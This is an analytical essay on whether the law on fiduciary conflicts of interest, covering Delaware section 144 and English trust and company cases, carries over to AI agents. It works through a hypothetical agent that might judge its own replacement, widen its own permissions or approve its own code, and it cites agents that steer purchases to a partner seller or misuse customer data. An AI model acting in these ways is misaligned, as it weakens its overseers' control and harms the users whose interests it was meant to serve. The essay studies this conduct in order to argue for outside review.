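# Whether the corporate conflict-of-interest analogy holds for AI agents

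## The conflict-of-interest rule in companies and its counterpart for AI agents

A fiduciary is someone the law obliges to act loyally for another person or organisation, called the principal. Company directors, trustees, and agents who buy, sell or negotiate for a client are all fiduciaries. They hold power over things that belong to the principal, who usually cannot watch how they use it. The law therefore imposes a duty of loyalty, under which fiduciaries must use that power for the principal's good and not for their own advantage.

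A decision-maker has a conflict of interest when something other than the principal's good could distort the judgment they owe the principal. Suppose a company's manager can set his own pay. Every extra dollar he awards himself comes out of the company's funds. Or suppose he owns a field the company needs for a warehouse, and he also decides what the company will offer for it. He gains from a high price, though his duty as manager is to get the company a low one. In both cases he has a stake in the decision, meaning that he, or someone with ties to him, stands to gain or lose from it.

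He may be honest, and may even pay himself less than the going rate and sell the field cheaply. He still has a conflict of interest before he decides anything, because the conflict comes from his position, which makes it structural. It becomes a proven conflict only when evidence shows that his stake influenced a particular decision.

The obvious remedy for a conflict of interest is to have someone else decide. A reservation is a rule that requires this. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, has a somewhat less strict version.

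### Section 144 of Delaware's company law

The rule is in section 144 of the Delaware General Corporation Law. According to H2O's casebook, the section dates from 1967, when Delaware codified the judges' existing practice of generally leaving a deal alone if disinterested people who knew the facts had been free to accept or refuse it. The present wording comes from the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), known as SB 21, which the governor signed on 25 March 2025. Under the old wording, a contract was not void merely because a director had an interest in it. If a deal meets the conditions, the new wording also bars courts from awarding damages against a director or officer because of the conflict, or granting equitable relief such as an injunction.

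For a deal between a company and one of its own directors or officers, the text of section 144, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, gives three ways to earn that protection:

- The board, or a committee of it, authorises the deal by the votes of a majority of its disinterested directors. They must know the material facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a stake, the approval has to come from a committee of at least two directors whom the board has found to be disinterested.
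- The disinterested stockholders approve the deal by a majority of the votes they cast, with full information and without coercion.
- The deal is fair to the company and its stockholders.

Delaware law allows the manager to sell his field to the company. He may propose and negotiate the sale, attend the meeting, count towards the quorum and even vote. If neutral directors approve the sale, knowing what part he played in starting and negotiating it, he is safe from suit in most circumstances. His own vote doesn't count towards that approval. The rule is weaker than one that reserves the decision for others, because he can still go ahead without neutral approval. He then has to rely on the deal being fair, and a judge will examine both the price and how the deal came about.

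### Who counts as disinterested

Under section 144, a director is disinterested, and so may give the neutral approval, if they are not a party to the deal, have no material interest in it, and have no material relationship with anyone who does.

A material interest is "an actual or potential benefit, including the avoidance of a detriment", beyond what the company or its stockholders generally receive. For a director, the benefit must also be one that "would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity of the director's judgment". A material relationship is a family, financial, professional, employment or other tie, and for a director it must meet the same condition.

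The manager is a party to the sale of the field, and that alone rules him out, however little he cares about the money. If his sister sits on the board, she is not a party, but the family tie probably rules her out too. A director who merely owns some of the company's shares has no material interest, because he gains from a good purchase as every other stockholder does. The words about avoiding a detriment cover a manager who votes on a plan to abolish his own job. He stands to receive nothing new, but he has an interest in the outcome. Under the phrase "would reasonably be expected", a court considers what a sensible observer would expect of someone in the director's position, so it doesn't have to determine what the director was actually thinking.

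The statutory term "disinterested director" combines two conditions that ordinary usage separates. A person is disinterested if he has no stake of his own in the decision, and independent if he has no tie to the conflicted party strong enough to bias his judgment. The manager's sister may have nothing to gain from the field, and so be disinterested in this narrower sense, but still not be independent of her brother.

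Delaware's standard for director independence is not very demanding. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under the stock exchange's rules, the courts presume that he is disinterested in any deal to which he is not a party, and only "substantial and particularized facts" can rebut that presumption. Being nominated by a person with an interest in the deal does not by itself disqualify a director.

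In *Ayers v. Foley*, Will (2026), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, applied the new text to a dispute over pay at Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer. The company's founder and chairman had asked for $60 million in stock. A committee of directors negotiated him down to $50 million and made its approval conditional on a second committee's approval. The stockholder who sued accepted that the second committee's two members were independent. In the same month, the first committee gave every non-employee director, including its own members, a special $100,000 stock grant and raised their yearly cash fee by $20,000.

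Will dismissed the claims about the chairman's $50 million grant. She let the claim about the directors' own pay proceed against the committee members who had approved it, since directors who set their own pay are "necessarily interested". The chairman's grant was five hundred times the size of each special grant to the directors, which shows how much it matters whether the decision-makers have a personal interest. The ruling does not show that the directors overpaid themselves, because it came at an early stage, when a judge takes the stockholder's allegations as true. Will called some of the company's points in defence persuasive, and she cited an earlier decision for the principle that a conflict of interest "is not in itself a crime or a tort".

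The same case suggests how close a tie the courts will tolerate. *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*, by Bouchard, Darby and colleagues, reports that the stockholder pointed to shared board seats, joint investments in sports teams and other business connections between the chairman and several directors. These were not enough to show that most of the board lacked independence from him.

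### Controlling stockholders and the ruling in Rutledge v. Clearway

Sometimes an owner has the conflict of interest. A stockholder is controlling if he holds a majority of the votes or has the right to choose a majority of the board. One with at least a third of the votes also qualifies if he runs the business and has, in practice, power equivalent to a majority holder's. When a controlling stockholder sells something to the company, the directors who decide whether to buy it may owe him their seats.

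Section 144 now covers these deals as well. Approval by either the disinterested stockholders or a committee of at least two disinterested directors, with authority to negotiate and reject the deal, is enough. Going-private deals, in which the controlling stockholder typically buys out everyone else and the shares leave the public market, require both approvals. The legislature may have been stricter about these deals because they end the other stockholders' part in the company. Even then, the controlling stockholder can instead prove that the deal was fair.

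The Delaware Supreme Court upheld this scheme on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The facts resemble the sale of the field. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors* (Bookout, Micheletti and colleagues, 2026), a stockholder of Clearway Energy, Inc. alleged that the company had overpaid its majority stockholder for an asset connected with a wind project in Idaho. He sued after SB 21 became law and challenged the statute on two grounds.

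One of the stockholder's arguments was that the legislature had taken away part of the Court of Chancery's jurisdiction in equity, which the Delaware constitution guarantees, by abolishing the remedies. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the defendants and the governor replied that the legislature had changed only the standard by which the court reviews conflicted deals. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously agreed with them. Justice Traynor described SB 21 as "a legitimate exercise of the General Assembly's authority to enact substantive law" (quoted in Jenkins, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*).

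The stockholder's other argument was that SB 21 applied to deals made before it became law, unless a suit was already pending on 17 February 2025, and so destroyed a right he already had. The court found it "highly questionable" that he had lost any such right, since he could still bring his claim and only the test had changed. It added that the law would satisfy due process in any event.

The court ruled that Delaware may have this rule, but it left to the legislature the policy question of whether one neutral approval protects the other stockholders well enough. Cooley notes that many saw SB 21 as an attempt to win back companies that were thinking of leaving the state, and Bucilla and Wright (2026) connect it with earlier decisions, including *In re Match Group*, that had widened the judges' fairness review of deals with controlling stockholders. There are therefore better grounds for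 copying section 144's structure than its exact thresholds.

### The counterpart for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions for someone with little step-by-step supervision. The corresponding rule for AI agents would be that an agent may not decide alone on matters that affect itself or its maker. A reviewer, who may be a person, a body such as a committee, or another AI system, would make or approve the decision instead. Like the manager with his field, the agent could still collect the figures and make a recommendation, as long as the reviewer knew what part it had played.

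Enforcement would have to work differently for AI agents, because Section 144 relies on the threat of a lawsuit and nobody can collect damages from software. The firm that uses the agent, or the developer that made it, would have to build in the rule beforehand, for instance by withholding the permissions the agent would need to act without approval.

A hypothetical mail-order firm has handed its software operations to an AI agent, which writes and installs code, monitors the servers and maintains the order database. The firm is the agent's principal, and an outside developer built the model it runs on. Five decisions come up in one week.

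1. Another developer offers a rival model at a lower price, and someone has to decide whether it should replace the agent.
2. The agent may read the live database but needs an engineer's consent to change it. Someone has to decide whether to widen its permissions so that it can make changes unasked.
3. The agent has rewritten the code that takes payments, and someone has to decide whether the work passed its tests and may go live.
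4. The firm needs a monitoring service. The agent's developer sells one, and so do several competitors.
5. Searches of past orders have become slow. An index, a lookup structure that spares the database from reading every record, would speed them up, and someone has to choose which one to add.

An agent's decision on whether it should be replaced resembles the manager's vote on the plan to abolish his job. The agent's developer also has a stake in the decision, since replacing the agent would lose it a customer. An agent that widens its own permissions is in roughly the same position as the directors of Fidelity National Financial when they set their own pay, although the agent would be giving itself power instead of money. In the payment code case, the agent would be reviewing its own work.

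The monitoring service is more like the Clearway purchase. The agent receives no money from the sale, but its developer does. A conflict that an agent has because its developer or operator has a stake is an inherited conflict. If the developer had also instructed the agent to recommend the developer's products, the agent would have a conflict of duties as well, which is a conflict between obligations to two principals with no personal gain involved.

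The decision about the index differs from the others because neither the agent nor its developer gains or loses by it, except in so far as the firm's searches get faster. Under the proposed rule, the agent would make this decision itself. Sending it to a reviewer too would take up the firm's time without removing any conflict.

### Three objections and a reply

One objection to the analogy is that an AI agent may have no personal interests. A manager who sells his own field to the company can spend the money, but it is far from clear that a model gains anything by staying in service. If it doesn't, there seems to be no conflict to guard against.

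The two cases also differ in how well the people who would decide instead can judge the matter. Directors who know nothing about land can hire a valuer, but an engineer who reviews the payment code may understand it much less well than the agent does, and may approve everything or block good work.

The substitute may also be an AI system, because a firm that uses an agent to save labour will be reluctant to hire people to check it. A reviewing model could favour work that resembles its own, or make mistakes on the same cases as the agent (correlated error).

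The reply to these objections is that fiduciary law applies because of a person's position and does not require proof of motive. The owner of the field cannot give neutral approval for its purchase, however honest he is. On this view, an agent that judges its own replacement is in the same position, whether or not it has anything that can properly be called an interest.

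## What fiduciary law requires someone to prove about a conflict

The claim that fiduciary liability depends on position rather than motive rests mainly on English cases about trustees and directors. The judges asked whether the fiduciary had a personal interest that conflicted with his duty, or had profited from his position. If so, they refused to consider evidence that he was honest, that the price was fair or that his principal was better off. Unlike a director under this old English rule, a Delaware director can defend a deal by proving that it was fair.

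### The English cases from 1726 to 1967

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease of the profits of a market for a child. Before the lease expired, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because he could not hold a child to its terms. The trustee then took a new lease for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, ordered him to transfer the lease to the child and hand over the profits he had made since the renewal.

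King did not accuse the trustee of fraud. In the judgment, reproduced in Casemine's *Keech v. Sandford*, he admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he thought beneficiaries would get few renewals if trustees could keep the leases that landlords refused to renew for them. A trustee who wants the lease has little reason to press the child's case. Wilde (2025), in *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*, notes there was no evidence that this trustee had failed to try to renew the lease for the child.

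In *Aberdeen Railway Co v Blaikie Brothers* (1854), a railway agreed to buy iron chairs, the castings that hold rails in place, from a firm of ironfounders in which the railway's chairman was a partner. The price was £8 10s a ton (vLex, *Aberdeen Railway Company v Blaikie Brothers*). The House of Lords held that the firm could not enforce the contract. Lord Cranworth explained that the chairman, as a fiduciary, owed the railway the lowest price he could get, while as a partner he wanted the highest. Cranworth would not consider whether the price was fair. It also didn't matter that the chairman was only one of several directors, because he owed the others his advice on the price. Under section 144, the other directors' votes could have saved the contract.

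In *Bray v Ford* (1896), Ford was a governor of Yorkshire College who also did paid work as its solicitor. Bray, another governor, accused him in a letter of improperly making money from his position, and Ford sued for libel. The House of Lords ordered a new trial because the judge had misdirected the jury about Ford's right to charge. Lord Herschell said that a fiduciary may not make a profit, or put himself where his interest and duty conflict, unless he has express permission. He treated the rule as a precaution against the danger that, "human nature being what it is", a fiduciary's interest would sway him. He did not think it was "founded upon principles of morality", and accepted that people could often break it without doing anything immoral.

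*Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver* (1942) shows how broadly the rule applies to honest conduct. Regal owned a cinema and wanted the leases of two more. It set up a subsidiary to take them, but the landlord wanted the subsidiary to have £5,000 of paid-up capital, and Regal could spare only £2,000. Four of Regal's directors each bought £500 of shares with their own money, the company's solicitor bought another £500, and the chairman, Gulliver, found outside buyers for the last £500. A few weeks later everyone sold at a profit of nearly £3 on each £1 share. Regal, by then under new owners, sued its former directors.

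The House of Lords accepted that the directors had acted honestly and still ordered the four to pay their profits to Regal. Lord Russell, in a passage that No5's *Case Digest April 2025 No. 8* (2025) quotes, held that liability arises from "the mere fact of a profit" made in such circumstances. The four were liable even though Regal could not have afforded the shares itself and the money would benefit buyers who had freely agreed to the price they paid. Gulliver, who sat on the same board and helped make the same decision, owed nothing because he had made no profit of his own. The solicitor kept his profit because the board had agreed to his purchase. The four directors could have kept theirs if the stockholders had approved.

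In *Boardman v Phipps* (1967) the principal gained as well. A family trust held 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a textile company. Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, one of its beneficiaries, thought the company was badly run. The trust could not buy more shares without a court's approval, and its most active trustee did not want it to. Boardman and Phipps bought most of the other shares with their own money, relying partly on what they had learned while representing the trust. They reorganised the company and made about £75,000, and the trust's shares gained about £47,000. Another beneficiary sued. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that Boardman and Phipps must hand over their profits, less a generous allowance for their work.

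According to Wilde, *Boardman* confirmed that this liability applies even if the fiduciary acted in good faith, caused no loss, benefited his principal, and earned the profit by his own investment and work. The judges were less clear about where the conflict lay. Lord Cohen thought that the trustees might have asked Boardman whether to seek the court's permission to buy the shares, and that Boardman could not have advised them impartially while he wanted the shares himself. Lord Upjohn, who dissented, saw no realistic chance that the trustees would have asked him.

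### Rukhadze v Recovery Partners

In 2025 a group of former directors and managers asked the UK Supreme Court to soften the rule. They had worked for businesses that were helping the family of a dead Georgian billionaire recover his assets. While still there, they disparaged their employers to the family and prepared to take over the work, then resigned and did it themselves. The trial judge ordered them to pay $134 million, their net profit less a quarter for their work and skill.

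The defendants argued that a fiduciary should owe only the profit he would not have made without breaching his duty. They said they would have won the same business lawfully if they had resigned before doing anything disloyal. Failing that, they argued that they should owe only half the profits, because the trial judge had found that the two sides would probably have agreed to an equal split without the breach.

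All seven justices dismissed the appeal. According to the official summary, the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), Lord Briggs, writing for the majority, took the view that the profits belong to the principal as soon as the fiduciary makes them. He did not treat the payment as compensation for a wrong. A court therefore asks whether the profit resulted to a significant extent from something the fiduciary had because of his position, without considering what might have happened otherwise.

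Wilde doubts that the majority dealt with both of the defendants' arguments. Wilde agrees that the court should ignore a fiduciary's argument that he could have resigned earlier, because he never did. But the trial judge thought that the equal split would probably have happened without the breach, and on Wilde's analysis the defendants arguably owed only half. Lord Leggatt, who wrote separately, did apply a "but for" test and still held them liable for everything. He compared what they did with resigning and leaving the business alone. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, also concludes that they would have lost under either test.

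This disagreement is about how much a disloyal fiduciary must repay. No justice made liability depend on bad faith, although the defendants had shown a great deal of it. Lord Leggatt came closest to reopening that question, saying that an argument for overruling *Regal* and *Boardman* would deserve serious thought if the fiduciaries were honest, made a profit for their principal that it could not otherwise have had, and could do so only by investing their own money. *Rukhadze* had none of these features, so the court's refusal to change the rule is weaker evidence about honest fiduciaries than it looks. *Accounting for Profits* nonetheless describes the court as highly unlikely to overrule the two cases, even on more favourable facts.

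The justices also disagreed about how the rule against profits relates to the rule against conflicts. Lord Briggs held that a fiduciary may have to hand over a profit even if he has broken no other duty, while Lord Burrows seems to have thought there must also be a conflict. In practice, a fiduciary who profits from his position nearly always has a conflict. The distinction between the two rules matters more for AI agents. An agent that decides whether a rival should replace it makes no profit that anyone could take away, so only the rule against conflicts could apply to it.

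### Three reasons for not asking about motive

Judges have given three main reasons for the strict rule. One is that motives are hidden. In *Ex parte James* (1803), where someone acting for a bankrupt's estate had bought the bankrupt's property, Lord Eldon said that "no Court is equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth" in most such cases. In *Keech*, nobody could tell whether the trustee had argued with the landlord as hard as he would have if he had not wanted the lease, and the trustee himself might not have known.

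A related reason is that the fiduciary holds the evidence. In *Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005), a fiduciary argued that he should keep part of a secret profit because his principals would have agreed to it if he had asked. The Court of Appeal refused. The principals' answer would have depended, as it often does, on matters that only the fiduciary knew about. This reason now carries less weight in England. Lewis Silkin's *Supreme Court upholds strict fiduciary profit rule* (2025) quotes a passage in *Rukhadze* according to which the reason courts exclude such hypotheticals has "nothing at all to do with" difficulties of proof. On the majority's view, the hypotheticals would be irrelevant even if they were easy to prove.

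Lord Briggs stressed deterrence. A fiduciary who knows that he will lose the profit has little to gain from a conflict and a good reason to ask for consent first. Briggs argued that if the fiduciary could keep whatever he might have made honestly, the duty to avoid conflicts would become a duty to have a good explanation ready. This reason applies only partly to an AI agent, because the firm can withhold the permissions the agent would need to act on a conflict and does not have to rely on the threat of a lawsuit.

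### Langbein and Leslie on the "no further inquiry" rule

Under the "no further inquiry" rule in American trust law, if a beneficiary shows that the trustee had a personal interest in a deal, the court will undo the deal at the beneficiary's request without asking whether it was fair or the trustee honest. Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, proposed replacing this rule. The court would still start by suspecting the trustee, but he could defend the deal by proving that he had made it in the beneficiaries' best interest, even if he also gained from it.

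Langbein thought that the fear of concealment was outdated. The old Court of Chancery was bad at finding facts, so a rule that required little fact-finding made sense. Modern courts can order parties to produce documents and allow witnesses to be cross-examined, and trustees must keep records and disclose what they do. He also thought that conflicts are common. Family members serve as trustees for one another, and trustees charge for their work, so the law has had to allow many exceptions.

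His other complaint was that the rule deters good deals along with bad ones. He summed up *Boardman*'s message to trustees as "Thou shalt not create value for thy trust beneficiary" whenever the trustee might benefit too. He also cited *In re Will of Gleeson*, an Illinois case from the 1950s. A woman died about two weeks before the lease on her farmland ran out, and one of the tenants was the man she had named as trustee. The trustee said he could not find a good tenant at such short notice, so he stayed on for another year at a higher cash rent. The court made him give up his profit.

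*In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005) is law professor Melanie Leslie's reply to Langbein, who had pointed out that corporate law dropped its own absolute ban without obvious harm. Leslie answered that directors face pressures that most trustees don't. Stockholders can sell their shares, and everyone can see from a falling share price that something is wrong. A beneficiary usually cannot leave the trust and may be a child, or not yet born. If trustees could argue fairness afterwards, more of them would risk a conflicted transaction, and beneficiaries would have to pay for a lawsuit to learn what had happened. An honest trustee loses little under the strict rule, because he can ask the beneficiaries or a court for permission beforehand.

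That last argument is the strongest, though it applies better to a sale that can wait than to a farm that needs a tenant within two weeks. Langbein's argument about evidence depends on what the records contain. An AI agent may leave a fuller record of its actions than any trustee does, but a list of the commands it ran may not show why it recommended one supplier over another.

Langbein and Leslie agree that a trustee with a stake in a deal deserves suspicion, and disagree only about whether the trustee may defend the deal afterwards. Neither would require the beneficiary to prove what the trustee was thinking.

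### Remote conflicts and neutral approval

The rule has never covered every imaginable conflict. Lord Cranworth's 1854 wording was very wide, covering any personal interest "which possibly may conflict" with the principal's. In *Boardman*, Lord Upjohn read those words narrowly. He required a "real sensible possibility of conflict" in the eyes of a reasonable person who knew the facts, so a merely imaginable chain of events was not enough. He dissented, but later judges have often used his test.

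Parliament adopted a similar rule in section 175 of the Companies Act 2006. A director must avoid situations in which he has an interest that conflicts, or possibly may conflict, with the company's. He does not breach this duty if nobody could reasonably regard the situation as likely to cause a conflict. In the mail-order firm example, the agent's developer might one day sell databases and profit from a particular choice of index. That possibility is too remote to bar the agent from choosing the index.

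Section 175 also lets the other directors authorise a conflict if the decision would pass without the votes of any director with an interest in it. Directors of a public company have this power only if its constitution grants it. A director's deals with his own company fall under section 177 instead, which requires him to tell the other directors about his interest before the company enters into the deal. The railway's chairman would now have to declare his partnership in the ironfounders, but the contract would no longer fail just because of it. Lady Rose relied on the Act in *Rukhadze* as a sign that Parliament did not think the fiduciary rules were out of date, but it is also a sign that Parliament was willing to let neutral directors relax them.

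American company law went further, since section 144 offers a choice between neutral approval and proof of fairness. The rule is easier still for some American agents. JD Supra's *Sole interest or best interest* quotes a model statute on powers of attorney, which people use to appoint someone to manage their affairs. An agent who acts with care and competence for the principal's best interest "is not liable solely because the agent also benefits". This is close to what Langbein wanted for trustees, and the article describes it as a dilution of the fiduciary principle.

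Whether the law forbids a conflicted decision depends on which branch of law applies. Trust law usually forbids it unless the beneficiaries, the court or the person who set up the trust has given permission, while company law usually allows it after disclosure or approval by people with no stake in it. A rule that an AI agent needs a reviewer's approval is closer to company law, except that the agent could not act without approval and then defend the result as fair.

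### Conflicts of duties

Section 175 also expressly covers conflicts of duties, in which a fiduciary need not stand to gain anything. The best-known English account of them is in *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1998). A solicitor acted for both a couple buying a house and the building society lending them the money. The society had asked him to report any other borrowing. He forgot that the couple had arranged to secure a small bank debt on the house, and told the society there was nothing to report. When the couple defaulted and the house sold at a loss, the society sued him.

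Lord Justice Millett set out what a fiduciary with two principals must do:

- He needs the informed consent of both before he acts for them, if their interests may conflict.
- He must serve each in good faith and must not deliberately favour one over the other.
- If he reaches a point where he cannot do his duty to one without failing the other, he must stop acting for at least one of them.

The solicitor had broken none of these rules. The society knew that he was also acting for the couple, and he had not hidden the debt to help them. He had made a careless mistake, for which he might be liable in negligence, but he had not been disloyal. As Wilde quotes Millett, a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best for his master is not unfaithful". Likewise, an AI agent that recommends the wrong monitoring service because it misread the price list has made an error that conflict-of-interest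 rules are not designed to catch.

In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), a Delaware case, a conflict of duties harmed minority stockholders. Signal, a conglomerate, owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, which concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. Signal paid $21, and UOP's other directors never saw the study. An extra $3 a share would have brought the minority stockholders more than $17 million while barely changing Signal's expected return.

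The Delaware Supreme Court held that a person who sits on two boards owes each company full loyalty, and that serving on both does not reduce the duty to either. The court did not need to find that the two directors had made any money for themselves. It added in a footnote that the result could have been entirely different if UOP had set up an independent committee of outside directors to negotiate with Signal.

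The mail-order firm's agent would be in much the same position as the two directors if its developer had told it to recommend the developer's own monitoring service, whether or not the agent itself wanted anything.

### Showing a stake and presuming its influence

In each of these cases, the person suing had to prove that the fiduciary had a stake or a second loyalty, but not that it had changed the fiduciary's decision. The trustee in *Keech* had the lease in his own name, the railway's chairman was a partner in the ironfounders, and the four directors of Regal owned the shares. The judges presumed influence only after someone had shown them facts like these.

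Gulliver did not have to pay because nobody could show that he had made a profit. The other four directors had been as honest as he was, but they were liable because they had profited. Likewise, the court in *Ayers v. Foley* found the chairman's business ties to the directors too weak, so it never had to consider whether those ties had influenced anyone.

Replies to the objection that an AI agent may have no personal interests often confuse proof of a bad motive with proof of a stake. Fiduciary law does not require proof of a bad motive, but it does not follow that the law will treat an agent as conflicted when nobody has shown that it has a stake. When Lord King refused to ask whether the trustee in *Keech* had been tempted, he already knew that the trustee stood to gain. A critic who says that a model gains nothing by staying in service is denying that it has a stake, and *Keech* does not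 rebut that objection.

A price list and a contract would show that the agent's developer has a stake in which monitoring service the mail-order firm chooses and whether it replaces the agent. Someone would still have to connect that stake to the agent, for example by showing that the developer trained or instructed the agent in a way that could favour the developer's own products. The connection is harder to make for the decision to give the agent wider permissions, because there may be no outside party who gains.

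Even when a stake exists, the presumption that it will influence the decision needs a basis. Lord Herschell based it on human nature. Lord Briggs did the same in *Rukhadze*, noting that the defendants could not claim that "human frailty in the face of temptation" had diminished. Macfarlanes' *Supreme Court affirms test for account of profits* reports that Lord Burrows also thought the justification still held because people had not changed. Judges can presume this about a trustee without hearing evidence because they know much about how people act when they stand to gain, but they have no comparable experience of AI systems. The same difficulty arises with Section 144's test of what "would reasonably be expected" to impair a director's objectivity, because that expectation is based on experience with directors.

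Judges complained of hidden motives and one-sided evidence. These problems apply to any decision-maker, human or not, whose reasoning is hard to inspect, and an AI agent may well be one. They are reasons not to require proof of influence where influence is already likely, but they do not make influence likely.

The rule can be justified without relying on human frailty. Stevens (2025), in *Rukhadze*, a note to a lawyers' mailing list, thinks the majority was wrong to discuss deterrence at all. He says a fiduciary must hand over his profit because loyalty requires it, and asks what Lord Briggs would say if someone proved that the rule did not change how fiduciaries behave. On Stevens's account the rule would survive, because the money would still belong to the principal. This explains *Regal* well, because the directors had money to hand over, but it helps much less with an agent's decision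 about its own replacement, where there is no profit and the only question is who should decide.

The rules about conflicts of duties are easier to apply to AI agents. Lord Justice Millett's requirement that a fiduciary stop acting when he cannot serve both principals does not depend on greed or weakness. A solicitor or an AI agent given two incompatible instructions cannot follow one without breaking the other. The mail-order firm would still have to show that its agent had received incompatible instructions, so it would need to know what the developer had told the agent to do.

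## Whether an agent without personal interests can have a conflict

Legal scholars were claiming that software has no stake in anything before today's AI agents existed. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes two of them. Margaret Jane Radin wrote in 2000 that computers "do not embezzle" and, outside science fiction, never go off on "a frolic" of their own. Courts have long used "frolic" to describe an employee leaving his work for his own purposes. In 2001, Anthony Bellia wrote that a bot "is not a utility maximizer".

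There are good reasons for this view. A model has no bank account, family or career. If the mail-order firm switches its agent off, the agent loses no property, and copies of the same model may keep working for thousands of other customers. Lord Herschell based the rule on human nature, which the agent doesn't have. On this view, the firm would be paying reviewers to guard against a temptation the agent doesn't feel.

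Kolt points out that Radin and Bellia wrote decades before the recent advances in AI. He describes the evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest as "limited (though growing)", but he doesn't think disloyalty depends on self-interest. If an agent uses a customer's confidential information to write personalised advertising, or to train a new model the customer never asked for, it has failed to act in the customer's interests, whether or not it gained anything. Kolt finds such behaviour unsurprising, since profit-seeking companies are building the most advanced agents.

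His examples show that an agent without interests can harm the person it works for. They don't yet show that such an agent can have a conflict of interest, because badly written software can leak data without having one.

### Davis's definition and a narrower one

The philosopher Michael Davis defines a conflict of interest by what it does to a person's judgment. *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* discusses an engineering professor whose university wants him on a committee that awards research grants, although he is applying for one himself. The vice-president suggests that the professor stay out of any decision that directly affects him. Davis thinks this is not enough, writing, "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve." The money is limited, so the professor gains whenever a rival's proposal fails, and people tend to favour their own work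 without noticing. He might also try so hard to be fair that he judges his rivals too leniently.

Davis distinguishes two ways an engineer can let a client down. She lacks competence if she doesn't know what other engineers would expect her to know. She lacks independence if she knows enough, but "pressures, loyalties, commitments, or the like" make her less likely to do the job as a competent engineer would. Greed is only one possible cause. An AI agent whose training left it with a habit of overrating its own code would lack independence in Davis's sense, even though it gained nothing. His committee example also suggests that the mail-order firm's agent should not score the rival model, even if someone else scores the agent.

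Schwab (2019) builds on Davis in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, defining conflicts by their threat to good judgment "in the broadest terms". *Beyond Money*, an article about doctors who refuse to provide some treatments on grounds of conscience, similarly argues that a doctor's moral convictions can create a conflict even if they damage his career.

*Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* (2004), a review of a book that Davis edited with Andrew Stark, defends a narrower definition, in which a person has a conflict only if she has difficulty carrying out her official duties, either because they clash with her own interests or because she wants to promote or thwart someone else's. The review's example is a father who is completely indifferent to his daughter's welfare. If his duties go against her interests, he has only an apparent conflict, because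 he has no trouble doing what he should. Under this definition, an agent equally indifferent to its developer's sales would have no real conflict either.

The law is closer to Davis's view of the father's case, because the test under section 144 is what a reasonable observer would expect of such a relationship, not how he felt about her.

Davis's definition has its own weakness, because almost anything can disturb judgment. *WHO's Attempt to Navigate Commercial Influence and Conflicts of Interest*, a commentary on nutrition policy, recognises two broad kinds of conflict, one between a person's obligations and his self-interest, and one between divided loyalties or duties. It objects to writers who would disqualify people for their earlier work or intellectual commitments. The objection is stronger for AI agents, because every model has leanings from its training data. The mail-order firm's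 agent may prefer a certain type of index because it has seen many examples of it. If that preference counted as a conflict, the agent could not decide anything by itself.

Davis has a partial answer, because he lets a client accept a minor conflict after a proper warning. A simpler limit is to require that someone stand to gain or lose by the decision. With that limit, Davis's definition is still useful because it shows how an agent could be unfit to judge without being selfish. But a definition can't establish whether a particular agent's judgment is disturbed.

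### Conflicts inherited from the developer or the buyer

If the stake need not belong to the agent, it may belong to the people who control the agent. Enriques and Zetzsche (2020) wrote *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* in reply to predictions that software would solve the problems of corporate governance and perhaps make boards of directors redundant. They argue that software reflects the interests of whoever designs or selects it. Suppliers soon learn who in a company chooses their products and build what those people like.

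Enriques and Zetzsche's main example is executive pay. A program could in principle gather data on thousands of pay packages and work out the best one for a company's stockholders. But Enriques and Zetzsche expect the program to produce the package that suits the managers if the managers choose it or supply its information. They would therefore ask whether the person who selects or controls the technology has a conflict.

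The mail-order firm could also easily overlook a conflict within its own management. Suppose its head of operations chose the agent and receives a bonus for reducing costs. A developer who wanted to keep him as a customer might design the agent's reports to make the savings look large. The firm could miss this conflict even after reading every contract the developer had signed.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example of a conflict that comes from the company behind an agent. A user tells a shopping agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys the more expensive one because the company has a deal with that seller. The user gets the right item within the price limit, and may never learn that he could have saved $25. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

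Riedl and Desai contrast this with mistakes, which they call the errant tool problem. One real shopping bot paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. The egg buyer and the user in the $450 example both paid too much, but someone else stood to gain from the choice only in the $450 example. Riedl and Desai conclude that loyalty is "not synonymous with alignment", the usual term for making an AI system act according to its users' values. An agent can be helpful, harmless and good at following instructions while favouring a seller.

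The $450 purchase is hypothetical, but *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, looks at a real product. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys things from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of "Alexa for Shopping", which also recommends products based on a user's shopping history. The service gives shoppers more choice, but Amazon benefits from keeping them in its app, from collecting data on what they buy from its competitors, and potentially from steering them towards its advertising partners. According to the brief, Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives.

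The brief describes a structural conflict, which it calls a "structural tension", but offers no evidence that the agent has steered anyone. Showing that it has would require linking Amazon's stake to the agent's choices.

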